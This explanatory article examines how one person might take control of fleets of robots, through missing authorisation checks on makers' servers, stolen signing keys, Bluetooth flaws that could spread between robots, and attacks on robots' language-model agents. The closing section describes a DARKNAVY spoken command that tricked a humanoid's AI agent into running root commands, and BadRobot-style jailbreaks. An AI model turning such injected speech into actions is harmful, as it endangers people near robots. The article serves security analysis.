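# Could one person take control of a fleet of robots, and would limits on speed and weight help?

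## What would it mean for one person to commandeer a fleet of robots?

A robot fleet is all the robots of one make or one operator that share software, servers or credentials. Most robot vacuum cleaners, driverless taxis, camera drones, four-legged inspection robots and humanoids belong to such fleets. Factories build thousands of near-identical units, which work among people in homes, streets and shops. Most stay connected to their maker, which sends new software to all of them from the same place. A takeover means gaining the power to command a robot against the wishes of its rightful user. Commandeering a fleet means taking over many robots at once through something they share, without breaking into each one separately.

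Makers have good reasons for this arrangement. A central update can repair a dangerous fault overnight in machines that no technician visits. But the same channel could carry a hostile command just as easily. In 2017 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes both cars and humanoid robots, said a fleet-wide hack was one of his biggest worries about self-driving cars. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at the policy research organisation RAND raised the same worry about robots of every sort, warning that millions of them may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary equipped with AI.

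That warning is about a future in which artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, runs on robots that move freely and have capable hands. Vermeer and colleagues also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think that existing security practice, properly applied, could contain much of the danger. But the narrower claim, that control of one point may bring control of many robots, depends on how commands reach the motors and does not require general intelligence.

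### The chain of command in a robot

The motors are at the bottom of the chain and turn wheels, rotors or joints. Each motor draws its current from a motor controller, a small circuit board that runs firmware (the low-level software stored in a robot that runs its motors, sensors and radios). Many times a second, the controller receives a target, such as an angle for the knee, compares it with the reading from the joint's sensor, and raises or lowers the current to reduce the difference. Makers often write caps on speed and force into this firmware. These caps are software limits, which means that a program enforces them and that reprogramming can change them. Software cannot raise the motor's maximum strength, which is a physical limit.

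The targets come from the main computer. In a humanoid, this computer reads the cameras, keeps the robot balanced and works out each step. It is often a small machine running Linux, an operating system also used on ordinary servers. A person with root access, which is full administrative control of the computer, can usually read every sensor, replace the programs and send their own targets to the motor controllers.

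An AI model runs on the main computer, or on a remote server that the computer consults. It turns camera images and an instruction, such as a request to fetch a cup, into a sequence of movements. This creates a vulnerability that older machines lacked, because an intruder may only need to give the robot an instruction, without changing any of its programs.

Instructions normally come from a person with a phone app or from a remote operator at a desk. Most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a human to steer the machine from a distance, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Musk told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that Tesla staff also currently use remote control to move stuck Cybercabs, the company's driverless two-seat cars without steering wheels,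 as Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reported. Such fleets can already be moved remotely, so an attacker would not have to build that capability.

Commands from the app usually pass through the maker's servers, which also record which account owns which robot. A robot that accepts commands from a server will accept them from whoever controls that server, unless the robot itself makes a further check.

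The update system gives the most control, because it can replace the software at every step below it. An over-the-air update is new software sent to robots through a network, often to a whole fleet. To keep out forged updates, the maker uses a secret signing key to compute a short signature for each update. Each robot carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them, and a properly designed robot rejects any update that fails the check. The check proves only that somebody used the signing key, not whether that person was the engineer on duty, a thief or an executive with a private purpose.

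The number of robots an attacker can control therefore depends on which part of the system they take over. A motor controller or main computer gives control of one robot, and a stolen app account gives control of the robots in one household or business. The remote-operation desk, the servers and the signing key can each give control of a fleet. Poor design can also let an attack on one robot work on others. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), by the venture investor Activant Capital, describes a flaw in the wireless setup of several robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged robots and humanoids. Every affected robot had the same built-in key, so an attacker who learned it from one could use it on the others.

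Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, divided the humanoid robot into seven layers, from its motors up to its interactions with people. They drew 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences from 89 studies, and found that weaknesses cluster where one layer accepts messages from another. They scored three humanoids on how well the defences covered the attacks, with results from 39.9% to 79.5%. The scores measure exposure to attack rather than past harm, and when the paper was written, nobody had publicly documented a major cyberattack on a humanoid.

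### Who might take control, and what they would gain

An outside attacker starts with no authority over the robots and must find a flaw or steal a secret. Most security engineering is designed to stop this kind of attacker. An employee of the maker who prepares updates or operates robots remotely already has working credentials for part of the chain. The remaining obstacle is whatever second approval or monitoring the company has put in place.

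The leaders of the company that makes or operates the robots don't need to break in. They can order staff to write and sign an update, and the robots will accept it because it is genuine. Whether this amounts to a takeover depends on the wishes of the rightful user, which are hard to determine when customers rent. IFR notes that "robots as a service", in which customers pay by subscription or use, is already the dominant business model for professional service robots in the United States. The power of the person at the top is also more than theoretical. Musk cited the prospect of "an army of robots" when he asked Tesla's shareholders for more control over the company, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk shuts down ‘4D chess’ theory on Tesla Optimus production* (2026).

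A government can break in as an outsider would, with more money and patience, or it can compel a maker within its jurisdiction to act. Compulsion could give it access to more than one fleet. Five Chinese companies led humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 and together accounted for 86% of the total, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026). Vermeer and colleagues fear that American dependence on Chinese suppliers would allow espionage and sabotage. These market shares indicate how many fleets one government might reach through its laws, though they aren't evidence that any government can already control the robots.

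Vermeer and colleagues instead sort attackers by size, into individuals, organised groups and adversary states. In their grid of possible effects, a lone individual can cause at most one mass-casualty event, and only groups and states can cause catastrophic damage. The grid mainly covers people who hijack robots that belong to somebody else. It is a poor fit for an individual who already holds a signing key, or who can give orders to those who hold it, because that person has the reach of a large organisation without needing one to break in.

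What the controller can do also varies. At a minimum, they can watch and listen through the cameras and microphones that the robots need for their work. They can also stop the robots with a single command, which takes no skill and is as easy with ten thousand machines as with one. Stopping a vacuum cleaner is only a nuisance, but driverless cars that halt together can block a city's roads, and an actively balanced robot, which needs power to stay upright, may fall on someone beside it.

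Steering robots remotely is more dangerous per robot but harder to do to many at once. Activant Capital describes how strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several US cities, drove them around people's homes and used them to chase pets. This kind of control requires one person per robot. A prepared sequence of movements could run on a whole fleet at once, but the robots wouldn't respond to what was in front of them.

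Giving the robots goals to pursue on their own removes this bottleneck, because the AI model in each robot directs its movements and the attacker doesn't have to. Vermeer and colleagues fear this ability most. Today, some robots can pursue goals on their own much better than others. A robotaxi can already drive itself through traffic to a given destination, but a humanoid that still needs a human operator for much of its ordinary work would be unreliable at carrying out an attacker's goals.

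### How many robots there are, and how heavy and fast

Most published figures count shipments or sales, which only loosely indicate how many robots are switched on at any moment. IFR recorded sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, which IFR does not scale up to the whole industry. A single maker's fleet can number in the millions. The Chinese maker Roborock (2026), citing the research firm IDC, reports that it shipped 5.8 million household cleaning robots in 2025. Five makers accounted for 75% of the 7.9 million robot vacuums shipped in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC data reported by 박 (2026) in *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*.

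Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Tesla is growing quickly from a smaller base. On 11 November, the Texas state register listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 from Waymo, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026). Tesla had listed 739 a month earlier. Registered cars may not all be in service.

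Estimates of four-legged robot shipments differ. The research firm Counterpoint put them at 46,000 in 2025 and 35,000 in the first half of 2026. 彭 (2026), in *中国四足机器人，再现无人机的全球统治力*, cites these figures alongside Chinese makers' share of the world's consumer drones, which is more than 70%. CNMRA reports a much higher estimate for 2025, about 82,000, which an industry alliance compiled from information from suppliers and manufacturers. By Counterpoint's count, Unitree had the largest share in the first half of 2026, with 37%, or roughly 13,000 robots.

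Unitree is also among the largest makers of humanoids. It shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, according to its prospectus as reported in Kiến Thức's *Unitree lên sàn bùng nổ* (2026), and more than 7,000 in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard. In the third quarter, it accounted for 26.1% of the just over 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide, according to Counterpoint's data in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). That brings Unitree's nine-month total to about 11,000, out of more than 38,000 worldwide. IFR's figure for 2025 is much lower, about 7,000, because it covers only humanoids taller than 140 cm, for commercial and professional work. Most of the recent growth has come from parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot, Unitree's main rival, expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, so one operator would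 have a sizeable fleet among crowds.

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has so far drawn more attention than its numbers warrant. Electrek reported that Musk predicted about 10,000 for 2025 but admitted in January 2026 that none was doing useful work, with only several hundred deployed for learning. Production at the Fremont factory in California had begun by Tesla's October update to shareholders. Tesla had not published a count or a price, and the first units go to an internal programme that collects training data, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). At the December meeting, Musk predicted that a useful Optimus would be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027.

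The machines differ in weight and speed by far more than their common name suggests.

| Type | Typical weight | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Household vacuum | 3–5 kg | 0.3 m/s |
| Consumer drone | 0.25–1 kg | 15–20 m/s |
| Four-legged robot | 15–60 kg | about 5 m/s |
| Humanoid | 35–70 kg | about 4 m/s |
| Robotaxi | about 2,000 kg | about 30 m/s |

The humanoid's speed is that of Unitree's G1, as reported in VietNamNet's *Công ty Trung Quốc tham vọng xuất xưởng 20.000 robot hình người* (2026). The other values are round numbers for common models and show only orders of magnitude. Four metres per second is a brisk run, too fast for many people to escape over any distance. When Musk announced Optimus in 2021, he promised that a person would be able to outrun it and probably overpower it.

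The damage from a takeover depends on how many robots one command can reach and how much harm each robot can do. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit, which a real attack would not reach because some robots would be charging, offline or alone in a room. At present, the more dangerous robots come in smaller fleets. Fleets of millions consist of slow machines that weigh a few kilograms, while two-tonne vehicles come in fleets of a few thousand. Humanoids are heavy and fast enough to injure people, but their fleets are still small. AgiBot's total production had reached 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Musk wants Tesla to build that many every week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026).

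## Can a break-in at the maker's servers give control of every robot?

Home and office routers normally block connections that start from outside, so a phone app can't connect directly to a robot over the internet. Instead, the robot opens a connection to its maker's server and keeps it open. The owner's app connects to the same server, which passes messages between the two. Makers of vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and cars all use some version of this arrangement because it works from anywhere and needs almost no setup by the customer. It also means an attacker doesn't have to find robots one at a time, because every robot that is online is already connected to a server that can send it commands.

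The server identifies each robot and app that connects (authentication), checks whether the app may command that robot (authorisation), and then passes the command on. A device or user proves its identity with a credential, which may be a password, a token (a string of characters that stands in for a password) or a certificate (a digital identity card stored in the machine).

If the maker leaves out authorisation, a credential that is valid for one robot works for all of them. A hotel would have the same problem if its locks checked that a key card came from the hotel but not which room it was for. An attacker doesn't need to steal a credential, because anyone who buys a robot gets a valid one. The mistake is easy to overlook because each customer's app requests access only to that customer's robot, so normal use doesn't expose it.

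### Tesla's "Mothership"

Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack* describes how Jason Hughes broke into Tesla's network in March 2017. Hughes sold parts from salvaged Teslas and had already been paid by Tesla for reporting a security flaw. He combined several small weaknesses in the network to reach Mothership, the server that carries remote commands and diagnostic data between Tesla and its cars. The server's main flaw was that Hughes could pose as any car in the fleet if he knew its vehicle identification number, and he had access to a Tesla database that listed those numbers.

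Hughes could then look up any Tesla and send it commands. A reporter gave him the number of the reporter's own Model S, and Hughes replied with its exact location. On the phone with Aaron Sigel, then Tesla's head of software security, Hughes asked for the number of the car nearest to Sigel, who was in California. From his home in North Carolina, Hughes then moved that car using Summon, a feature that lets owners move an empty car a few dozen feet forwards or backwards.

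Hughes had access to the whole fleet, but Electrek describes only that one car moving. He did not drive a car through traffic, and Teslas at the time had no remote feature for doing so. Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and the others in the chain within days. It paid Hughes $50,000, several times its official maximum.

The public did not know about this when Musk warned of a fleet-wide hack in a talk to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that July. He gave the example of a prankster sending every self-driving Tesla in the country to Rhode Island, which he said would be the end of the company. According to Electrek, he wanted every car to have a button that "no amount of software can override", which would give the occupants control and cut the link to the servers. He added that the motor and brake systems had their own encryption, so an intruder in the car's computer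 could not take them over. Such a button protects people inside the car if they notice the trouble in time, but it doesn't protect a pedestrian in front of an empty car.

In 2026 Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, told the US Senate Commerce Committee that Tesla's driving controls sit in a central layer that nobody can reach from outside the vehicle. He also said that nobody had ever taken control of Tesla's vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* disputed this, citing Hughes and Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent. In 2016 Keen's researchers operated the brakes of a Model S from 12 miles away, and Tesla fixed the flaw within ten days.

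Electrek is right about the history, but it also acknowledges several points in Tesla's favor. Hughes and Keen both reported what they had found, and Electrek knows of no evidence that a malicious attacker has ever controlled a Tesla remotely. Since 2017 Tesla has enlarged its security team, raised its maximum payment for a reported flaw to $15,000 and entered its cars as targets in Pwn2Own, a hacking competition. Experts have told Electrek that Tesla's security is now much better.

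Moravy's description of the protected layer may be accurate too, but that layer wouldn't have stopped Hughes. He sent a command that the car was designed to accept from Mothership, without breaking into the driving controls. What a similar intruder could do today depends on what Tesla's staff can do remotely, which now includes moving stuck Cybercabs.

### Vacuum cleaners by the thousand

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner made by the Chinese drone company DJI, with a PlayStation controller. In February 2026 he connected a home-made app to DJI's servers, using the token from his own robot. Robots in 24 countries responded, roughly 7,000 of them according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* and 6,700 according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. TechSpot gives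 a figure of more than 10,000 for DJI devices in general, and Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that devices other than vacuum cleaners responded.

Authentication had worked, since Azdoufal was a DJI customer with a genuine token. He told The Verge that he had not cracked or bypassed anything. DroneXL (2026) explained that DJI had left out any rule on the message server to limit a login to the customer's own robot.

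The evidence is strongest for spying. Azdoufal, working from another country with only the serial number of a Verge journalist's Romo, could tell that it was cleaning the living room with its battery at 80%, and he produced an accurate map of the home. He said he had tried remote driving and the live camera with a friend, but he couldn't drive The Verge's own Romo when he tried. Headlines about a robot army therefore overstate what he demonstrated. He could collect data from thousands of homes, but nobody has reported that he drove thousands of vacuum cleaners, or tried to.

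DJI told The Verge that it had been working on a fix before the story came out, and it sent out updates. SlashGear reports that some problems remained at the time, including a way to view video without the security PIN. Azdoufal was later told of a $30,000 reward. DJI confirmed that it had paid a researcher but did not say whom or for which finding.

A few months later, a researcher who uses the name tokay0 published a similar flaw in vacuum cleaners from Shark, a SharkNinja brand. Each Shark robot uses a certificate to identify itself to a server that SharkNinja rents from Amazon Web Services. SharkNinja had not restricted each certificate to its own robot, so someone who took the certificate from one vacuum cleaner could use it to send commands to others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. Edwin Shuttleworth, who tests systems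 for the security company Finite State, called the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" in Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*.

In the Shark case, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 serial numbers pass through one Amazon region (a group of data centres) in 24 hours. Of those machines, 673,816, or 44%, replied to a harmless probe, which suggests that they had the vulnerable feature. He did not take control of any of them, and tested control only on vacuum cleaners he had bought himself. He used the certificate from one to gain root access to another, of a different model, and watched the live picture from its camera.

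The figure of 673,816 is a fair estimate of how many machines an attacker might have reached in that region in a day, assuming they all behaved like the one he controlled. It may be too low for the company as a whole, because it leaves out Shark robots in other regions. But Amazon had divided its service into regions, and a certificate worked only within its own, so no single certificate could have reached every Shark vacuum in the world.

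The repair took 20 weeks, although it required no new software on the robots. By his own account, tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. SharkNinja acknowledged the report on 12 March, said in late April that it was still under review, and then missed a date it had promised in July. He recorded the flaw as patched on 20 July, and SharkNinja says it has "completely addressed" the problem. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. Tesla, by contrast, had fixed its main flaw in one night. A maker can repair a server for the whole fleet at once, so how long a fleet stays exposed depends largely on how seriously the company takes the first report.

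Hughes, Azdoufal and tokay0 each moved or controlled very few machines, but much of the reason is that they held back, so the small numbers don't show that a takeover of thousands is impossible. Driving strangers' robots is likely to be a crime, and a researcher who wants a reward has good reason to stop at one demonstration. A server that accepts a command for one robot the sender doesn't own will usually accept the same command for the next, and a short program can go through a list. Whether the makers would have noticed a larger attack is untested. A large number of commands from one account is conspicuous, and an alert engineer could have shut the server down, which would have ended the attack and probably the normal service too.

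### Heavier machines

A hijacked vacuum cleaner can film a family but can hardly hurt anyone. Yarbo, a company based in Shenzhen, makes robots that weigh about 90 kg, more than most humanoids. They drive on tank treads and push or pull attachments such as a mower and a snowblower. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes how the security researcher Andreas Makris controlled Yarbo's robots from Germany.

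Makris was tracking more than 11,000 Yarbo robots worldwide. While Hollister watched over video, Makris interrupted a robot that was mowing a field in upstate New York and steered it with an onscreen joystick. Later, with the permission of an owner in California, Hollister lay down in the path of another robot. Nothing in the machine stopped Makris from driving it up onto Hollister's chest, where it pinned him until Makris backed it off.

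The blades weren't spinning, and Makris drove the robot in reverse so that the treads would reach Hollister before the blades. He did not show that he could run the blades against a person, but he says an attacker could reprogram the robot to start them and could send a command that releases the red emergency stop after somebody has pressed it. If he is right, Yarbo's emergency stop was a software limit, unlike the button Musk had described.

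Yarbo's server had the same flaw as DJI's and Shark's. NIST's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's public list of vulnerabilities, records that the company's cloud did not check which robot or user a credential belonged to. Yarbo had also built the same credentials into every copy of its app. The entry warns that removing those would not be enough, because any one customer's login could still reach the fleet. *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also concludes that an attacker could potentially send operating commands to the fleet. Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open your home network* puts the number of affected robots at roughly 6,000, a little over half of Hollister's count.

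At first, Yarbo told Makris that his robot was "completely secure". Makris found no security contact at the company and published his findings without waiting for a fix, which researchers generally avoid because it also informs criminals. Yarbo then accepted his core findings and apologised. It temporarily switched off the remote channel its engineers used for diagnosis, then replaced shared credentials with a separate one for each device, so that losing one would not endanger the rest. Yarbo later said the key repairs were complete.

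Mammotion, a better-known mower maker than Yarbo, has had similar trouble. *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (Olivier, September 2026) reported 14 flaws in the company's services. Some of them allowed remote control of a mower, and an attacker could have harvested about 337,000 customer accounts.

Humanoids have had the same gap in authorisation, with a smaller effect. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., one of Unitree's servers would give the secret key of a G1 humanoid to any logged-in customer, without checking who owned the robot. The researcher Olivier Laflamme used this as one step towards root access. He still had to be within Bluetooth range of the robot, so the server alone did not give him control of the fleet. Unitree added the missing check in July 2026, before he published.

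Modern Robotics & A.I. also gives figures from a new public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, which a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched on 2 December. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, an attacker could use 167 over a network without logging in or needing the owner to do anything. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical effects. It could confirm a fix for only 127 of the 255, about half, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. These figures count published flaws, so they don't show what share of robots is vulnerable. An attack over a network can also mean one over the robot's own Wi-Fi. Anyone on the Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, could steer it without a password, but an attacker could control only one robot at a time this way.

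### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a stolen login

An intruder with a login can use the commands the server offers, such as driving, stopping or looking through the camera. This access lasts until the maker cancels the credential or repairs the server, and it leaves the robots' software unchanged. A signing key lets an intruder mark altered software as genuine and so change what the robots do in response to any command. The new software could raise the speed caps in the firmware, ignore the stop button in the app, or run normally for months and then act on a set date. It could also reject the maker's later updates. The maker would then lose the quick central repair that ended the Tesla, DJI and Shark cases, and technicians would have to restore the robots by hand, one at a time.

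A thief who has the signing key also needs a way to send software to the robots, normally through the maker's update server. Robots that check signatures will refuse a forged update from someone who controls that server but lacks the key. An intruder can avoid both obstacles by slipping code into an update before the maker's staff sign it, because the maker then signs and delivers the code itself. The defences therefore have to cover every step from writing the software to installing it on the robots.

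Tesla began checking its cars' software for a signature after Keen's researchers attacked the Model S. They had got in through a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot and loaded their own software, which the car accepted unsigned. J.B. Straubel, then Tesla's chief technology officer, said that without such checks the door was "thrown wide open" whenever anyone found a new vulnerability. Signing could not have stopped Hughes a few months later, because he sent ordinary commands without changing any software.

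Robot mowers have also had weaknesses related to their update systems. CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-1612* (2026), a notice from Poland's computer emergency team, describes the program that updates the Robolinho mowers of the garden-tool maker AL-KO. The program contained keys to the company's online storage, and anyone who extracted them could read at least some of the files there. Replacing an update would take much more than the ability to read files, and CERT Polska does not report that anyone did it.

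The Yarbo case is a better example of persistence, although the company itself had installed the hidden remote-access channel that persisted in its robots. The channel survived both factory resets and ordinary firmware updates, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity agency. Owners could not switch it off. Makris found that a firmware update also restored the default root password, which was the same on every robot, replacing any better one the owner had chosen.

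A login can sometimes lead to the same result. SharkNinja's server passed on commands that the vacuum cleaner ran with root access, which is usually enough to install software. Fixing the server stops an intruder from sending new commands but doesn't remove anything already left on a robot. A maker that discovers such a flaw late therefore has to inspect its robots as well as its server, and few owners would know how to check their own.

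### How much skill a break-in takes now

Hughes needed years of practice with Tesla's software and had to combine several flaws to reach Mothership. Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers. Reconstructing a program's design from the finished product, known as reverse engineering, was once slow work for specialists. Makris also had an AI model write most of the code for the map on which he displayed the Yarbo robots.

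Both men could already program or break into systems, and DJI's server was a far easier target than Tesla's network. AI saved them time, but their cases are weak evidence that a beginner could do the same. The steps left to Azdoufal were not difficult, though. Once his app could communicate with the server, the missing check gave him access to other people's robots, and he found the flaw by accident.

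A missing authorisation check is a logic bug, which older automated tools struggle to find because the software does the wrong thing without crashing. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic's security researchers reported that Claude models, given code and no hints, found 11 of 21 known logic bugs and discovered new ones elsewhere. Attackers seldom have the source code of a maker's server, although they can take apart the maker's app. The maker has the code, so the same models should help defenders more with this weakness, provided that the maker runs them before selling the robots.

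Criminals use AI too, and AI companies have reported break-ins carried out with their models. DJI, SharkNinja and Yarbo had each left out a basic check, and in all three cases the person who noticed chose to tell somebody. As AI makes such gaps easier to find, more people will look for them at more companies, including small robot makers that skilled attackers would previously have ignored. A maker with such a gap can rely less and less on it being found by someone who will report it, like the engineer who found DJI's.

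## Can a takeover spread from one robot to the next?

A break-in at a server reaches only the robots connected to that server, but a hijacked robot might be able to break into others nearby by radio. Most robots carry short-range radios, and many work, charge and wait beside others of the same make. Staying off the internet, which is often a sound defence for ordinary computers, wouldn't protect a robot from this kind of attack.

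Malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help is called a worm. A robot worm needs a weakness that every robot shares, because the same method has to work on each one. It also needs a radio link that accepts messages from unknown devices, and enough control of the first robot to run programs on it and use its radio. Someone who can only steer a robot can't make it attack another one wirelessly.

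Ordinary engineering choices often give robots both a shared weakness and an open link. Factories load the same software, with the same flaws, into every unit. A new robot doesn't have its owner's Wi-Fi password, so it has to accept the password from a phone it has never connected to before, usually over Bluetooth, a radio link that works across a room or somewhat further. If the maker leaves this channel open after setup and doesn't properly check who is using it, a stranger nearby can use it too.

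### Unitree's Bluetooth flaws

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a weakness of this kind on 20 September 2025 and called it UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Anyone within Bluetooth range could gain root access. The setup channel relied on one built-in key shared by all these robots, treated anyone with the key as the owner, and did not check the contents of the messages it received.

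Makris and Finisterre described the flaw as wormable, because an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots in range and break into them automatically. They inferred this from how the flaw works, and their published demonstration only restarted a robot. The inference is strong because a hijacked robot has the same kind of radio as the attacker's laptop and can run the same program. But it doesn't show how long each infection would take or how often it would fail.

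The two researchers had first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped replying in July, and the researchers published before a fix was available. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the repairs and would send them out soon. Makris warned that an intruder could block new firmware without the owner noticing, so an update might have come too late for robots that were already infected. He was also worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2 and had not answered his warning.

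Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, examined the G1 more fully in the same month. In *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), he and the two discoverers of UniPwn reported that the flaw also affected Unitree's R1 humanoid and had remained through several firmware versions. They also found a second shared key, which protects the robot's configuration files and was identical on the several G1s they checked. Anyone who extracts it from one robot can remove that layer of protection on all the others. The researchers did not test whether a takeover could spread between robots.

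Despite the flaws they found, they rated the G1's security design as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. In comparing it with the rest of the industry, they also credited it with having no built-in secrets, which contradicts their own findings. If the rest of the comparison is roughly right, the average commercial robot is easier to break into than the G1. Researchers concentrate on Unitree largely because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, so the number of published Unitree flaws is weak evidence of how its rivals compare. When the security company DARKNAVY tested a four-legged robot from Deep Robotics, another Chinese maker, it gained control within an hour, as Qiao (2025) reported in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*.

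Olivier Laflamme's UniBLEed, published on 27 August 2026, came closer to showing spread. It gave root access to any G1 EDU, the version for research and education, that was within Bluetooth range and ran firmware up to version 1.5.2. Whether other Unitree models have the same flaws is unconfirmed, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*. A hijacked G1 could use the same attack on the next one, but Laflamme tried this on only two robots in one room, as Paganini (2026) noted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. A test with two robots can show only a single step of spread, not whether the second robot would infect a third or how the attack would behave among dozens of robots whose radios interfere with one another.

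Unitree could have stopped a worm built on UniBLEed more easily than one built on UniPwn. UniPwn used a key built into every robot, so an attack needed no internet connection and Unitree could not have blocked it from its servers. UniBLEed needed each robot's own key from Unitree's server, so a worm would have had to request a key for every new robot. Unitree could refuse such requests, and did once it had added the missing ownership check in July 2026.

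That repair kept people out of strangers' robots but did not fix the flaws in the robot itself. When Laflamme published, G1 owners could still recover their own robot's key, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). This gap would matter most in a depot where one operator's account covers every robot, because a worm that had stolen the account's login could in principle have kept spreading after July. Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked it himself, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Each robot remains vulnerable until it installs that version.

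Unitree had become much easier to deal with by then. According to Qiao, it set up a security department in the second half of 2025, while Deep Robotics and EngineAI, another Chinese maker, had not. It paid Laflamme a reward, and he described working with the company as close to ideal. When a maker responds to security reports, a worm has less time to spread, although firmware still takes longer to fix than a server.

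### A spoken command in Shanghai

Two DARKNAVY researchers, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai, gave the most complete public demonstration of a takeover spreading between robots at the 2025 GEEKCon hacking competition in Shanghai. They spoke to an internet-connected Unitree humanoid and gained full control of it through a flaw in the AI agent that interprets its voice commands. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), the hijacked robot then took less than three minutes to take over a second, offline robot through a short-range wireless link. To show the possible harm, the researchers had a hijacked robot walk up to a mannequin and punch it to the ground.

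The attackers staged this demonstration themselves, the reports of it are second-hand, and one success doesn't show how often the attack would work. The accounts also leave some doubt about which wireless technology it used. Fanatical Futurist names near-field communication, the technology in contactless bank cards, which works over a few centimetres. A worm that used it could spread only between robots that were almost touching. OODAloop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* mentions only short-range wireless signals. The summary of a later talk by Qu and his colleagues, *Skynet Starter Kit*, describes hijacking Unitree robots through Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi and LoRa, a type of radio link designed for long range. The attack is more likely to have used one of these than near-field communication, and any of them would let a worm spread across a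 room.

Qu took over another Unitree humanoid in front of Qiao in December 2025. After about a minute, the light on its head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. The demonstration supports the short takeover times claimed at GEEKCon, at least for a practised attacker and a single robot.

The team presented more of its work that month at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. The link between a G1 and its handheld remote control was unencrypted and barely checked who was sending commands, so an attacker could steer a stranger's robot without its pairing password. Unitree told the researchers that it could fix this flaw only in the next generation of hardware, according to heise's *39C3*. Robots already sold will presumably have the flaw for as long as they work. But it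 lets an attacker only steer the robot, not run code on its computer, so a worm could not use it to copy itself to other robots.

### Misleading the AI model

The attack at GEEKCon began with speech because the robot's AI model turns whatever it hears into actions. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* explains that earlier industrial robots repeated fixed programs inside cages, and engineers could make them safe by working out where the arm would travel. A robot that runs on a language model has no such fixed path. It also receives both its owner's requests and a stranger's tricks as words, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

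*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that voice interaction could get robots controlled by language models to break their safety rules. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) described a test, shared at the robotics conference IROS in October 2026, in which a hacked robot stabbed a model of a human hand. DARKNAVY's attack went further than getting a robot to do one forbidden thing. The sentence caused the AI agent to run system commands with root access, so the attacker could install software and no longer had to persuade the model.

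Speech alone reaches only the robots within earshot, usually one at a time. Text can travel further. Qu and his colleagues report that an attacker could combine a single sentence, spoken or typed, with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to gain complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. That would be a fleet takeover, but the attacker would reach the fleet through the cloud flaw, as in the server break-ins at DJI and Shark. The sentence only gets the attacker from a robot's voice assistant to its operating system. heise describes a network of thousands of hijacked robots as a theoretical possibility, and the researchers did not build one. heise also repeats their estimate that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s, which is hard to reconcile with the company's prospectus, which gives a figure of about 5,500 humanoids of all models for 2025.

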